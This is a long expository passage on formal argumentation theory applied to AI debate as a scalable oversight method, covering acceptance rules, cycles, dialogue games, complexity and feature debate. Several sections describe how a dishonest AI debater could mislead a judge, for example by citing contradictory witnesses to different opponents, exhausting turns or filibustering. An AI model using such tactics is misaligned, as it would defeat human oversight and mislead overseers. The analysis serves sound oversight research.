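The one-way attacks do affect what an overseer could learn by checking arguments in pairs. Suppose that someone asserts each of the three premises separately. None of these assertions attacks another, so the set is conflict-free, even though the three cannot all be true, like the statements about the heights of Jane, Martha and Karen. But the argument for *q* attacks the assertion of "not *q*", and none of the three assertions attacks that argument. Any argument that attacked it would have to conclude "not *p*" or deny "if *p* then *q*", and so would attack one of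 the other assertions. The set is therefore not admissible.

Symmetric attacks would not expose the problem. Under rebutting, two arguments attack each other if their conclusions are negations of each other. The three assertions are still conflict-free, and because every attack is mutual, they are also admissible. Vesic proves that no symmetric attack relation gives Cayrol's correspondence, and under rebutting some extensions rest on premises that contradict each other. So with classical logic, defence adds only ordinary logical consistency to a pairwise check.

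### The objection to logic-based argumentation

Some researchers regard Cayrol's correspondence as a main objection to purely logic-based argumentation. Building all the arguments and attacks takes effort, but it only produces a list of maximal consistent subsets that one could have computed directly. The objection also applies to debate. If two debaters draw only classical consequences from a shared set of premises, and continue until they have made every possible argument, the outcome shows only which premises are compatible.

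Vesic and van der Torre replied in 2012 that the correspondence does not hold for all logic-based argumentation. Vesic reports that they found a large class of logic-based systems whose extensions differ from the maximal consistent subsets but still meet basic requirements, such as being consistent and containing the consequences of what they accept. Whether the correspondence holds depends on the definition of an attack.

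However, a different result is not necessarily better. Vesic examines ten definitions of attack, and only three give the correspondence. He proves that the other seven don't by finding extensions with contradictory premises. A judge using one of these seven would sometimes learn less from the surviving arguments than from a consistency check.

Vesic also defends argumentation in cases where the correspondence does hold, because argumentation can explain a verdict. Someone who asks why a conclusion stands can see an argument for it, the attacks on that argument, and the replies, without looking at unrelated premises. This matters for oversight because Cayrol's theorem compares argumentation with a judge who can find every contradiction in the premises, which a person with ten thousand pages of training logs can't do. A debater who points out two contradictory entries adds no new information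 to the logs, but the judge might never have found those entries.

### Where one-way attacks come from

The correspondence requires that arguments attack each other only if their premises are jointly inconsistent. Vesic proves this for every acceptance rule that accepts only conflict-free sets. The proof is that if two arguments had compatible premises, some maximal consistent subset would contain all those premises, so one extension would contain both arguments, and neither could attack the other.

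The attack from *b* to *a* violates this requirement. It could be true that the model passed its evaluation, that the questions leaked, and that the model is safe, so a consistency check would accept all three statements together. The attack adds that if the questions leaked, passing is no reason to believe the model is safe. A list of compatible statements doesn't include this information about which statements support which.

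Adding the unstated premise that the model had never seen the questions would let the consistency check find the problem, because the leak contradicts that premise. But somebody first has to notice that the argument depends on it, and an opponent looking for a weak point has a reason to search for such premises.

Rules that only usually hold can also produce one-way attacks. In an everyday example from Young, one argument is that Mary does not limit her phone usage and therefore has a large phone bill. The other is that Mary has a speech disorder and therefore limits her phone usage. The second argument's conclusion, that Mary limits her phone usage, contradicts an assumption of the first, but having a large phone bill contradicts nothing in the second.

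Classical logic would allow a counterattack. If a speech disorder strictly implied limited phone usage, then unlimited usage would imply that Mary has no speech disorder. This step, called contraposition, creates an argument against the attacker's premise. A rule of thumb need not support contraposition. Most people with a speech disorder may limit their phone usage even if most of those who use the phone freely are happy to talk. *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (Borg, 2018) relates arguments from assumptions to maximal consistent subsets, and many of its proofs need a form of contraposition.

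Borg also divides premises into facts, which nobody may attack, and assumptions, which may conflict with each other. An argument that uses only facts can attack others but cannot be attacked. If the judge treats the logs as a fact, the claim of a leak cannot be defended against *c*, and {*b*} no longer survives. A consistency check that also treated the logs as a fact would reach the same verdict, since it would keep only the assumptions compatible with them. In both cases, the judge's gain comes from the decision to trust the logs.

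Preferences between conflicting claims work in much the same way. Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020), in *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases*, start with a set of recorded facts, some of which contradict each other, and a ranking of some facts above others they conflict with. They first treat each conflict between two facts as an attack in both directions. If *y* ranks above *x*, they then delete the attack from *x* on *y*, leaving only the attack from *y* on *x*.

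An example with the same structure as one in their paper has four claims about a file of test questions:

- Ana, and nobody else, opened the file.
- Ben, and nobody else, opened the file.
- Nobody opened the file.
- Somebody opened the file.

There are three maximal consistent subsets. Two of them combine the claim that somebody opened the file with the claim about either Ana or Ben, and the third contains only the claim that nobody opened it. Suppose the claims about Ana and Ben come from two access logs, the claim that nobody opened the file comes from a summary, and the claim that somebody did is a rumour. The judge trusts each log more than the summary, and the summary more than the rumour. The summary's claim can't be defended against either log, so only the first two subsets survive. Both contain the rumour, so the judge can accept it despite trusting it least.

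This verdict goes beyond consistency, but it adds nothing to consistency and the ranking combined. Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that the stable extensions are exactly the Pareto-optimal repairs, which are the maximal consistent subsets that can't be improved by adding a fact and dropping only facts ranked below it. Amgoud and Vesic had proved a similar extension of Cayrol's theorem in 2010, for premises with priorities. If someone had forged both access logs, the ranking would be wrong and the judge would accept the rumour for no good reason.

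Rankings often reflect differences in the strength of evidence. In one version, each fact gets a reliability score, and the fact with the higher score wins any conflict. An overseer with good scores could use them to choose among the consistent positions directly, without a debate. A debate helps with this choice only if the debaters bring out evidence about which sources deserve trust. That is plausible when one side can show the judge a log entry and the other has only an accusation, but less plausible when the judge must take both sides' word for how reliable their sources are.

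### A verdict that comes from an omission

A framework can also contain a one-way attack merely because somebody left out the reply. Vesic illustrates this with two arguments. To put the example in the terms of the running dispute, let *r* be "The developer held the test set out of training" and let *q* again be "The model is safe":

- *A*: *r*, and if *r* then *q*; therefore *q*.
- *B*: not *r*.

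*B* attacks *A* by direct undercut because *B* negates *A*'s premise *r*. *A* does not attack *B*, because *A*'s conclusion *q* is not the negation of "not *r*". The only preferred extension is {*B*}, so the judge concludes that the developer did not hold out the test set.

The premises alone don't yield such a verdict. Together, the two arguments use *r*, "not *r*" and "if *r* then *q*". These premises have two maximal consistent subsets, one with *r* and "if *r* then *q*", and one with "not *r*" and "if *r* then *q*". Consistency alone gives the judge no reason to favour either subset, so the framework seems to provide some further information.

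The missing argument is *C*, which simply asserts *r*. The premises allow it, since *A* already relies on *r*, and it has exactly as much support as *B*. *B* and *C* attack each other, and *B* still attacks *A*. This is the same pattern as in the natural reading of the running example. Once the proponent repeats the premise *r*, there is no longer a single verdict, because the preferred extensions are now {*B*} and {*A*, *C*}, one for each maximal consistent subset.

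Vesic considers two ways to treat a framework with missing arguments. Adding them before deciding what stands suits modelling a reasoner who has unlimited resources and takes all the information into account. Leaving the framework as it is suits recording a dialogue in which the speakers have not said everything. Cayrol's theorem covers only complete frameworks, and Vesic warns that there is no reason to expect the extensions of an incomplete one to match the maximal consistent subsets.

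A debate transcript is an incomplete framework, and some of its one-way attacks may exist only because the debate ended too soon. The judge therefore has to consider why nobody replied. A debater rewarded for winning is very unlikely to forget to repeat a premise, so omissions as crude as the one in this example should be rare. The reason is less clear when a debater doesn't answer a difficult technical objection, because the answer may have been too long to state.

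### Scoring a defence without an answer key

Experiments on debate usually use questions with known answers, so that researchers can check whether the right side won. Many moral questions have no agreed answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, therefore scored how well models could defend their verdicts, whatever the verdicts were. Their procedure has four phases:

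1. A model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning before the verdict from the justification after it, and put each through the remaining phases.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides what type of argument the text contains, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy. Each type comes with standard critical questions, which Claude rewrites to fit the dilemma.
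3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each grade the answers. They ask whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They also grade the defence as a whole.

The critical questions serve as the attacks. They depend on the type of argument, so defending an appeal to consequences requires answering different questions than defending an appeal to a rule. A verdict can score well whether it rests on consequences or on a rule.

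Nine models each responded to 200 dilemmas from the deliberately ambiguous part of the MoralChoice benchmark, producing 6,778 graded defences. A defence failed if it got the lowest grade on at least one criterion. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the remaining cases.

On average, 18.2% of the graded defences failed. The rate was 1.0% for GPT-5.4, between 3% and 13% for six other models, 50.6% for Llama 3.3 and 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two accounted for about two thirds of all failures. Llama's rate is partly an artefact, because the model often did not follow the required answer format. Claude graded its own defences, but this does not seem to explain its high failure rate, because GPT-5.4 found them insufficient about as often.

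The judges also recorded whether each model held to its position under questioning, though this grade did not count towards failure. In 144 cases, or about 2%, the model contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument, and all 144 defences also failed as a whole. But these made up only 12.4% of the cases in which a model failed to give sufficient grounds when answering individual questions. A check for contradictions would have missed about seven in eight of these failures, so the critical questions revealed more than inconsistency.

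It is less clear that they found bad reasoning. Defences graded poorly for their grounds were about as long as those graded well, but they contained about 50% more words such as "might" and "perhaps". The models had mostly qualified their claims when challenged. On an ambiguous dilemma, that may be evasion or the right response to a good question. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their grades cannot distinguish the two. Without a correct answer to compare against, nobody can say how many of the additional failures were mistakes.

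Even if a justification survives questioning, it may not be the argument that led the model to its verdict. For every model whose reasoning the researchers could classify, the justification used a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications.

A good defence of each verdict also doesn't make the verdicts consistent with one another, since this procedure tests each verdict separately. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models failed tests of coherence in related work on moral decisions by AI agents, even though most of them could defend individual verdicts well.

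## Does the verdict depend on the rule for accepting arguments?

Two judges who agree about every attack in a debate may still accept different arguments, because they may follow different acceptance rules. Dung's rules give the same result for the chain *c* → *b* → *a*, and for every finite framework in which no path of attacks leads back to its start. They can give different results if there is such a cycle.

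### Why cycles matter

A procedure from Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, shows where the trouble starts. It builds the grounded extension by sorting arguments:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

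An undecided argument must have an undecided attacker. If it had an accepted attacker, step 2 would have rejected it, and if all its attackers were rejected, step 3 would have accepted it. Its undecided attacker must also have an undecided attacker, and so on. In a finite framework, this chain of attackers eventually repeats an argument, which makes a cycle.

So without cycles, nothing stays undecided, and the grounded extension attacks every argument outside it. Every complete extension contains the grounded one, and adding any argument to it would create a conflict, so there is only one complete extension and the verdict is the same under every rule. Some cycles also leave only one extension. If two logs contradict each other and an unattacked argument proves that one of them is forged, the procedure rejects the forged log and accepts the other.

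### Three disputes with cycles

Suppose that the developer in the running example has two access logs for the file of test questions:

- *e*: The first log shows that only Ana opened the file, and Ana does no training work.
- *f*: The second log shows that only Ben opened the file, and Ben does no training work.

The logs attack each other. As in any two-argument cycle, the grounded extension is empty and each log by itself is a preferred extension. Each is also a stable extension because it attacks the only other argument.

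The second dispute is between three auditors. The first reports that the second is unreliable (*x*), the second reports that the third is unreliable (*y*), and the third reports that the first is unreliable (*z*). No two reports can be accepted together, because one always attacks the other. No report can be accepted alone either, because none attacks the report that attacks it. For example, *z* attacks *x*, but *x* attacks only *y*. The only admissible set is therefore the empty one. There is no stable extension, because each report attacks only one of the other two.

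In the third dispute, the two logs, *e* and *f*, replace the single log *c*. Both attack *b*, the claim that the test questions leaked, and *b* attacks *a*, the claim that the model is safe because it passed its evaluation. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded procedure accepts nothing. But {*a*, *e*} and {*a*, *f*} are both preferred extensions, and *a* belongs to both.

| Dispute | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
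|---|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory logs | empty set | {*e*} and {*f*} | {*e*} and {*f*} |
| Three auditors | empty set | empty set | none |
| Two logs that both answer *b* | empty set | {*a*, *e*} and {*a*, *f*} | {*a*, *e*} and {*a*, *f*} |

It is debatable whether the judge should accept *a* in the third dispute. One reason to accept it is that the charge of a leak fails whichever log is right. But the logs can't both be right, so at least one of the developer's logs is wrong, and whatever corrupted it may have corrupted the other. Accepting *a* assumes that one of the logs is accurate, and nobody in the debate has argued for that.

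### Standing in some extension or in all of them

A judge with several extensions has to decide whether to accept only the arguments in all of them (sceptical acceptance) or any argument in at least one (credulous acceptance). In the third dispute, each log is in some preferred extension, but only *a* is in all of them.

In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada describes the choice as between what can be accepted and what has to be accepted. An argument is in some preferred extension if at least one reasonable position (a complete extension) includes it. It is in the grounded extension if every reasonable position includes it. The grounded test is stricter than requiring an argument to be in every preferred extension, because someone who accepts neither log and suspends judgement on *a* also holds a reasonable position.

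A judge who accepts any argument that appears in at least one extension can end up with incompatible advice. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* gives the example of a doctor who must start treatment X, start treatment Y, or wait for more data. The framework has three stable extensions, one for each option, so the judge would accept all three options even though none is in every extension. By the paper's count, the extensions for the two treatments differ on six arguments, while the extension for waiting differs from each of them on only four, so waiting shares some of its reasons with each treatment.

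In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken argues that the right standard for accepting arguments depends on whether the question is about beliefs or actions. John wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town that day. He can't work in a car or on a bus, so he can't do both. If he has no reason to prefer either goal, he can rationally pick one. Then Bob tells him about a train, on which he could work. Mary says there will be a strike, but Bob doesn't believe it. If John trusts both friends equally, it would be irrational to plan on catching the train merely because one consistent position is that it will run.

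By this reasoning, a judge deciding whether a model is safe should require more of an argument than membership in one extension. Membership in one would be enough if the judge were choosing between two equally good ways of testing the model.

The stable rule also breaks down when there are no stable extensions, as in the auditors' dispute. Every argument is then trivially in all of them, including arguments that contradict each other. Caminada notes that under this rule an argument's status can depend on unconnected parts of the framework. Adding the three auditors to an unrelated dispute would remove that dispute's stable extensions too. A debater who was about to lose could therefore make the verdict meaningless by starting an irrelevant dispute, so the stable rule is a poor choice for judging debaters who want to win.

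### When the stable and preferred rules agree

Every stable extension is also preferred, so the two rules differ only when some preferred extension leaves an argument undecided. This cannot happen if all attacks are mutual and no argument attacks itself. Dung gives another sufficient condition. An argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if a path with an even number does. Dung calls an argument controversial with respect to another if it does both. In a finite framework, the rules agree if there is no cycle of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the next.

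The auditors' reports fail this test. Three attacks lead from *x* back to *x*, so *x* indirectly attacks itself. It also indirectly defends itself, because a path of zero attacks counts as even.

*When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, October 2026) proves more general guarantees, some of which trace paths only through one-way attacks. Suppose that the second auditor finds the first auditor unreliable in return. The cycle of three attacks remains, so Dung's condition still fails. But the only one-way attacks now run from *y* to *z* and from *z* to *x*, and one of the new conditions guarantees that the stable and preferred semantics agree. The only preferred extension is {*y*}, which is stable because *y* attacks both other reports. The grounded extension remains empty because every report still has an attacker. The dispute had no winner before the extra objection, and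 now the second auditor wins under two of the three rules.

Zhang and Liu also show that a judge who has settled part of a dispute can check their condition on just the rest. If the condition holds for the arguments that an admissible set leaves undecided, then every preferred extension containing that set is stable.

### Defences that change with the attack

All of Dung's rules require a single position that answers every attack at once. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, propose a weaker requirement, which they illustrate with a murder-mystery example. Miss Scarlett claims not to have been at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard and Mr. Green each contradict this, but Mustard saw Scarlett leave by the west exit and Green by the east exit at the same moment. Two more witnesses then testify:

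- Mrs. White says that Mustard and Professor Plum were in the lounge with her all evening, so Mustard saw nothing.
- Professor Plum says that Green and White were in the study with him all evening, so Green saw nothing.

White's and Plum's stories contradict each other, so Scarlett can answer Mustard by citing White, or Green by citing Plum, but cannot consistently do both. Dung's preferred extensions are White's testimony with Green's, and Plum's testimony with Mustard's. Both rule out Scarlett's alibi, while the grounded rule leaves it undecided.

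Andrews and colleagues object that this treats the two sides unequally, because Scarlett has to tell one consistent story while the accuser may switch between two accusations that can't both be true. They call a claim statically tenable if, for every consistent set of objections, some consistent position containing the claim answers every attack from that set. Scarlett's alibi passes this test. It also passes the test for strong tenability, in which the dispute continues over several turns and each side may add arguments but not withdraw any. The verdict on the alibi therefore depends on the acceptance rule.

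The weaker rule creates a problem for an overseer who runs several debates about the same claim. An AI debater could cite White against one opponent and Plum against another, and win both times. The overseer would discover the contradiction only by checking whether the two transcripts are consistent.

Tenability also disregards objections that defeat themselves. Suppose a debater attacks the claim that the model is safe by citing a company memo that says no company memo is reliable. If nobody answers this objection, Dung's rules won't accept the claim, even though the objection undermines itself. Under tenability the objection doesn't count, because a consistent opponent could not hold it.

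### Winning a discussion

The contest between a proponent and an opponent that matches the grounded rule has counterparts for the preferred and stable rules. In each game, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when the matching rule accepts it. The games for the grounded and preferred rules are nearly the same. Players take turns attacking the other side's last argument, and a player who cannot move loses that line of play. Modgil and Caminada separate the two games mainly by who may repeat an argument:

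- **Grounded game:** the proponent may not repeat an argument within a line of play. The opponent may.
- **Preferred game:** the opponent may not repeat an argument within a line of play. The proponent may, but must not play anything that conflicts with the proponent's earlier arguments.

This changes the result for the two contradictory logs. In the grounded game, the proponent plays *e* and the opponent replies with *f*. Only *e* attacks *f*, and the proponent may not repeat it, so the proponent loses. In the preferred game, the first two moves are the same, but the proponent may play *e* again. The opponent's only reply is *f*, which the opponent may not repeat, so the proponent wins.

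In Vreeswijk and Prakken's earlier game for the preferred rule, as Prakken restates it, the opponent also may not repeat an argument within a line. The proponent may not use any argument the opponent has played, and the opponent wins by playing an argument the proponent has played. The game gives the same result for the two logs. With the three auditors, the proponent plays *x*, the opponent replies *z*, and the proponent replies *y*. The opponent can then attack *y* with *x*, the proponent's opening argument, and win by showing that the proponent's position contradicts itself.

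The repetition rule determines who loses a stand-off, where neither side has anything new to say. Under the grounded rule, the proponent has to break the stand-off or lose, and under the preferred rule, the opponent does. Irving and colleagues' rules for AI debate have no such rule, so the judge has to decide which side loses.

To test whether an argument is in every preferred extension, the players need a different game, in which they put forward whole admissible sets. In the dispute with the two logs and the leak, the proponent opens with {*a*, *e*}. The opponent answers with {*f*}, which attacks *e*. The proponent must then find an admissible set that contains *a* and is consistent with {*f*}, and offers {*a*, *f*}. The opponent can't extend {*f*} into an admissible set that conflicts with {*a*, *f*}, so the proponent wins, and *a* is in every preferred extension.

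In many of these games, the proponent can win once without having a winning strategy, and such a strategy can be very large. Caminada describes a family of frameworks in which the number of branches in the winning strategy for the grounded game doubles with every four arguments added, reaching 2,048 at 44 arguments.

Caminada also describes games in which a single victory is proof. In his preferred game, the opponent may return to any of the proponent's earlier statements and raise another attack on it, and the game ends only when no attacks are left or the proponent has failed. A similar game for the grounded rule needs at most 88 moves for the framework with 44 arguments, if the proponent plays well. This helps an overseer who sees only one transcript, but only if the opponent knows all the attacks and the debate is long enough to include them.

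### What each verdict costs to compute

The rules also differ in how much computation they take. For a finite framework, the standard results are:

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in some preferred extension, or in some stable one? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
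| Do the stable and preferred rules agree? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it statically tenable? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it tenable over several turns? | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means that a fast method exists. The other questions have no method that is fast on every framework unless P = NP. Most researchers believe that the Π₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder than the NP-complete and coNP-complete ones, and that the PSPACE-complete question is harder still. Dvořák and Dunne explain NP and coNP in terms of witnesses in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*. For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer has a witness that is quick to check. For example, if an argument is in some preferred extension, the witness is an admissible set that contains it. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has such a witness.

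These classes suggest how much an opponent can contribute. If the question is whether an argument is in some preferred extension, and the judge has the full list of attacks, a single model can give the judge an admissible set containing the argument to check. The opponent would be needed only to supply attacks that the judge doesn't know about. For a question in Π₂ᵖ, one set is not enough, because the claim is that every challenge has an answer. Here the opponent also helps by choosing the hardest challenge.

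All of these are worst-case computational demands. A transcript with twenty arguments has only about a million possible sets of arguments, so a computer can check them all. The demands matter more when debaters raise thousands of arguments, or when a person has to check the sets unaided.

### Which rule do judges follow?

A judge who must name a winner can't follow any of these rules all the time. In the dispute between the two logs, the grounded rule accepts neither and the preferred rule allows either, so a judge who picks one must rely on something else, such as prior beliefs or the debaters' style. Taking several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, could produce a split that reveals the stand-off, unless the same bias sways every vote the same way.

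Language models seem to follow formal verdicts only roughly. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models read debates as ordinary dialogue and rank the arguments, then compared their rankings with those of a formal theory in which attacks lower an argument's score and supporting arguments raise it. The rankings agreed moderately well, but less so when the debates were longer or their statements were out of order. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the measured gap is probably out of date. The formal theory also assigns graded scores, so we can't tell from the results whether the models' judgements were closer to the grounded rule or the preferred one. A more direct test would give a judge disputes on which the rules differ. For instance, a judge who accepts *a* in the dispute with the two logs, but refuses to endorse either log, is not following the grounded rule.

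Another option is to choose the rule in advance and let a program apply it. The decision methods in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) use the grounded extension. This makes the last step predictable, but somebody still has to decide which arguments attack which, and judges can disagree about that as well.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) varied the standard for a successful attack. In its system, agents with different philosophical outlooks challenge each other's beliefs, and a separate model judges every exchange. The judge scores each side on logic and ethics, then combines the two scores using weights that the experimenter sets. A side wins only if it leads by at least a fixed margin. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

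Changing only the weights can reverse a verdict. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the required margin is 0.2. The challenger wins by 0.3 if only logic counts, and the defender wins by 0.5 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, the exchange is unresolved because the defender's lead of 0.1 is smaller than the required margin.

Giovannelli and Kent had an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debate whether free will exists. All the agents and the judge were copies of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. They ran ten debates of five rounds under each of three standards, always from the same starting beliefs. The Empiricist came out ahead when the judge scored only logic and when it weighed logic and ethics together, because the Supernaturalist's claims failed when challenged on whether any evidence could refute them. When the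 judge scored only ethics, the Supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments.

Differences between the debates may explain part of this reversal. When the judge upholds a challenge, the defender has to weaken its belief before the next round, so debates that began from the same beliefs could soon contain different arguments. Having several judges score one fixed transcript would separate the effect of the standard from that of these revisions. Scoring a question about free will on ethics alone is also an extreme choice. The mixed standard favoured the same side as logic alone, so smaller differences between judges may matter less.

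## Does the verdict depend on the order and number of arguments?

An acceptance rule gives a verdict on a finished graph, which does not record the order in which the arguments were made. If the debaters had stated *c* before *b*, the chain *c* → *b* → *a* would be the same and {*a*, *c*} would still be accepted. But a real debate reveals the graph one argument at a time and stops at some limit, so the judge may have to decide before the graph is complete.

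Suppose that the dispute over the leaked test questions goes on for two more turns. Let *d* and *e* now stand for these arguments:

- *d*: The logs cover only files that the developer's staff collected, and the training data also included public web pages.
- *e*: The developer searched those web pages before training and removed every copy of the test questions.

Argument *d* attacks *c*, and *e* attacks *d*. The verdict on *a*, the claim that the model is safe because it passed its evaluation, changes with every turn:

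| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | Does *a* stand? | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*a*} | Yes | Proponent |
| *a*, *b* | {*b*} | No | Opponent |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | {*a*, *c*} | Yes | Proponent |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | {*b*, *d*} | No | Opponent |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | {*a*, *c*, *e*} | Yes | Proponent |

In a chain without branches, *a* stands whenever the number of arguments is odd. The opponent therefore wins with a limit of four turns and the proponent wins with a limit of five, whether or not the questions leaked. The limit affects the verdict unless one side runs out of replies before reaching it.

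### One transcript or a whole strategy

Even if a debate ends because one side has nothing left to say, its transcript shows only one of the paths that a winning strategy has to cover. If each of the proponent's arguments faces ten possible objections and the opponent speaks three times, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 such paths. A win shows that the proponent has a winning strategy only if the opponent chose the best objection every time. The proponent can also lose despite having a winning strategy, because they may have overlooked a better reply.

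One debate can cover more of these paths if the debaters may return to earlier points. In an example from Prakken (2005), *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then returns to Paul's claim that the car is safe and objects that its top speed is very high.

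Prakken defines who is ahead at any point in such an exchange. A move is "in" or "out" by the same rule the grounded procedure uses to accept or reject arguments, except that a move is always in once the other player has conceded to it. The proponent is the current winner if the opening move is in. Paul is losing at the end of the example because he has not answered the objection about speed.

Prakken adds a relevance condition to keep the players to the point. A player may make an attack only if it changes the status of the opening move. The player who is losing always has the turn. Paul may now attack the objection about speed, but he may not say more about newspapers, since that would not put him ahead.

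The condition prevents padding, but it also means that every permitted attack changes the current winner, so a player is always ahead if the judge stops the debate right after their attack. An attack can also take very little effort, because asking "why?" about a premise counts as an attack until the other side gives a reason. Prakken observes that a player can filibuster by challenging the premises of every new argument, so real disputes often end by agreement or outside intervention.

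Prakken proves that, under three assumptions, the proponent is currently winning exactly when the premises the players have defended support the proponent's claim under the grounded rule. The assumptions are that the dialogue is finite, that nobody has conceded anything, and that the players have made every counterargument they could build from the premises already stated. The theorem holds with or without the relevance condition, but that condition can make the third assumption harder to meet by ruling out a move.

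A version of the running example shows why the last assumption matters:

1. The proponent says the model is safe because the training team ran the evaluation and the model passed.
2. The opponent says the test questions leaked into the training data.
3. The proponent says there was no leak, because the training team never had access to the test set.

The proponent is currently winning. But if the training team never had access to the test set, it must have run the evaluation with something else, so the result is weak evidence about safety. The opponent hasn't noticed this, and a judge who only tracks replies will miss it too. An overseer could find the problem without a debate, by checking one debater's statements against each other. Some protocols also allow only one reply to each move, so the opponent could not raise the problem even after noticing it, because it has already used its one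 reply to the proponent's opening argument.

### What a short debate leaves out

How long a debate must be depends on how many facts the answer depends on. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this in a simplified game called feature debate:

1. The world is a list of features, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them.
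2. Two debaters who know all the features each state an answer.
3. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The debaters don't lie about features, because the judge could check and penalise a lie.
4. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to reveal.
5. Each debater is rewarded for being closer than the other to the judge's final estimate.

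If each debater can reveal *N* features and the answer depends on at most *N*, the debaters' best strategy is to state the true answer, because either could reveal all the relevant features alone. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

In the first kind, one side needs to present more evidence than the other. Suppose a model is safe only if it passes four separate tests, it has passed all four, and the judge initially gives it an even chance on each. In a four-round debate, the honest debater reports all four results and the judge becomes certain that the model is safe. In a three-round debate, the honest debater can report only three, while the opponent states true but irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the model a 50% chance of being safe. If the judge had initially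 given the model a 1% chance on each test, the final estimate would be 1%.

With the second kind, each new fact reverses the verdict. Suppose a calculation has four steps with a sign error in each, so the errors cancel. The judge initially gives each step a 1% chance of a sign error. As the debaters reveal the errors one by one, the judge's probability that the result has the wrong sign goes from 4% to 97%, 2%, 99% and finally 0%. After the first and third errors, the judge is very confident in the wrong conclusion.

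The third kind lets a dishonest debater use up the honest debater's turns. For example, the dishonest debater might reveal that the evaluation software crashed halfway through, and the honest one then has to spend a turn explaining that staff reran the whole evaluation. The two facts together don't affect the correct verdict, but the honest debater has one less turn to present evidence that does. The loss is greater when a problem that can be raised in one sentence takes several turns to explain.

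Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting some of these failures by checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. Suppose that with the best play on both sides, the judge ends at 0.3 if the debater arguing for the higher answer speaks first, and at 0.8 if that debater speaks second. The two estimates are 0.5 apart, so at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. A large difference between the two results is therefore a reason to distrust the debate.

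Finding no difference when the order changes is weaker evidence than finding one. In the three-round debate about four tests, the judge ends at 50% whichever debater starts, even though the model has certainly passed.

The order stops mattering if the facts are independent pieces of evidence about the answer, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters simply present their strongest facts. The number of rounds can still matter. Suppose the odds start even, one side has facts that multiply them by 8, 4 and 2, and the other has three facts that each divide them by 4. The odds are 2 to 1 in the first side's favor, or 67%, after both the first and second rounds. The judge reaches the correct figure of 50% only after the third.

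Unlike real debaters, those in a feature debate can't make a broad claim and wait for the opponent to refute it. In a real debate, the honest debater in the example could say that the model passed all four tests, and the opponent would be unable to name one it failed. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate. These claims save time only if the judge can infer something from the lack of a refutation, which the judge in a feature debate doesn't do.

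### What the choice of a reply reveals

Two economists had already worked out how much a listener can gain from such inferences. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein consider a question with five aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters. The listener wants to side with the debater whom most aspects favour, but has time for only two arguments. The debaters know all five aspects, cannot lie, and may cite only aspects in their own favour. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, and the listener chooses a rule in advance that gets as few of them wrong as possible:

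| Format | Fewest cases the listener can get wrong |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater gives an argument, then the other replies | 3 |

The result depends heavily on the listener's rule. If a single speaker can win with any two arguments, the listener wrongly decides all ten cases in which exactly two aspects favour the speaker. The listener can reduce this to four by requiring both arguments to come from the same group of aspects, either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. A speaker with three favourable aspects always has two in the same group, while a speaker with only two often does not.

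One of the best rules for an argument and a reply is this:

| First debater cites | Second debater wins by citing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, the order of the same two arguments can decide the winner. The first debater wins if they cite aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, and also if they cite 3 and the second replies with 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule treats at least one pair of arguments this way, even though the aspects are equally important and independent.

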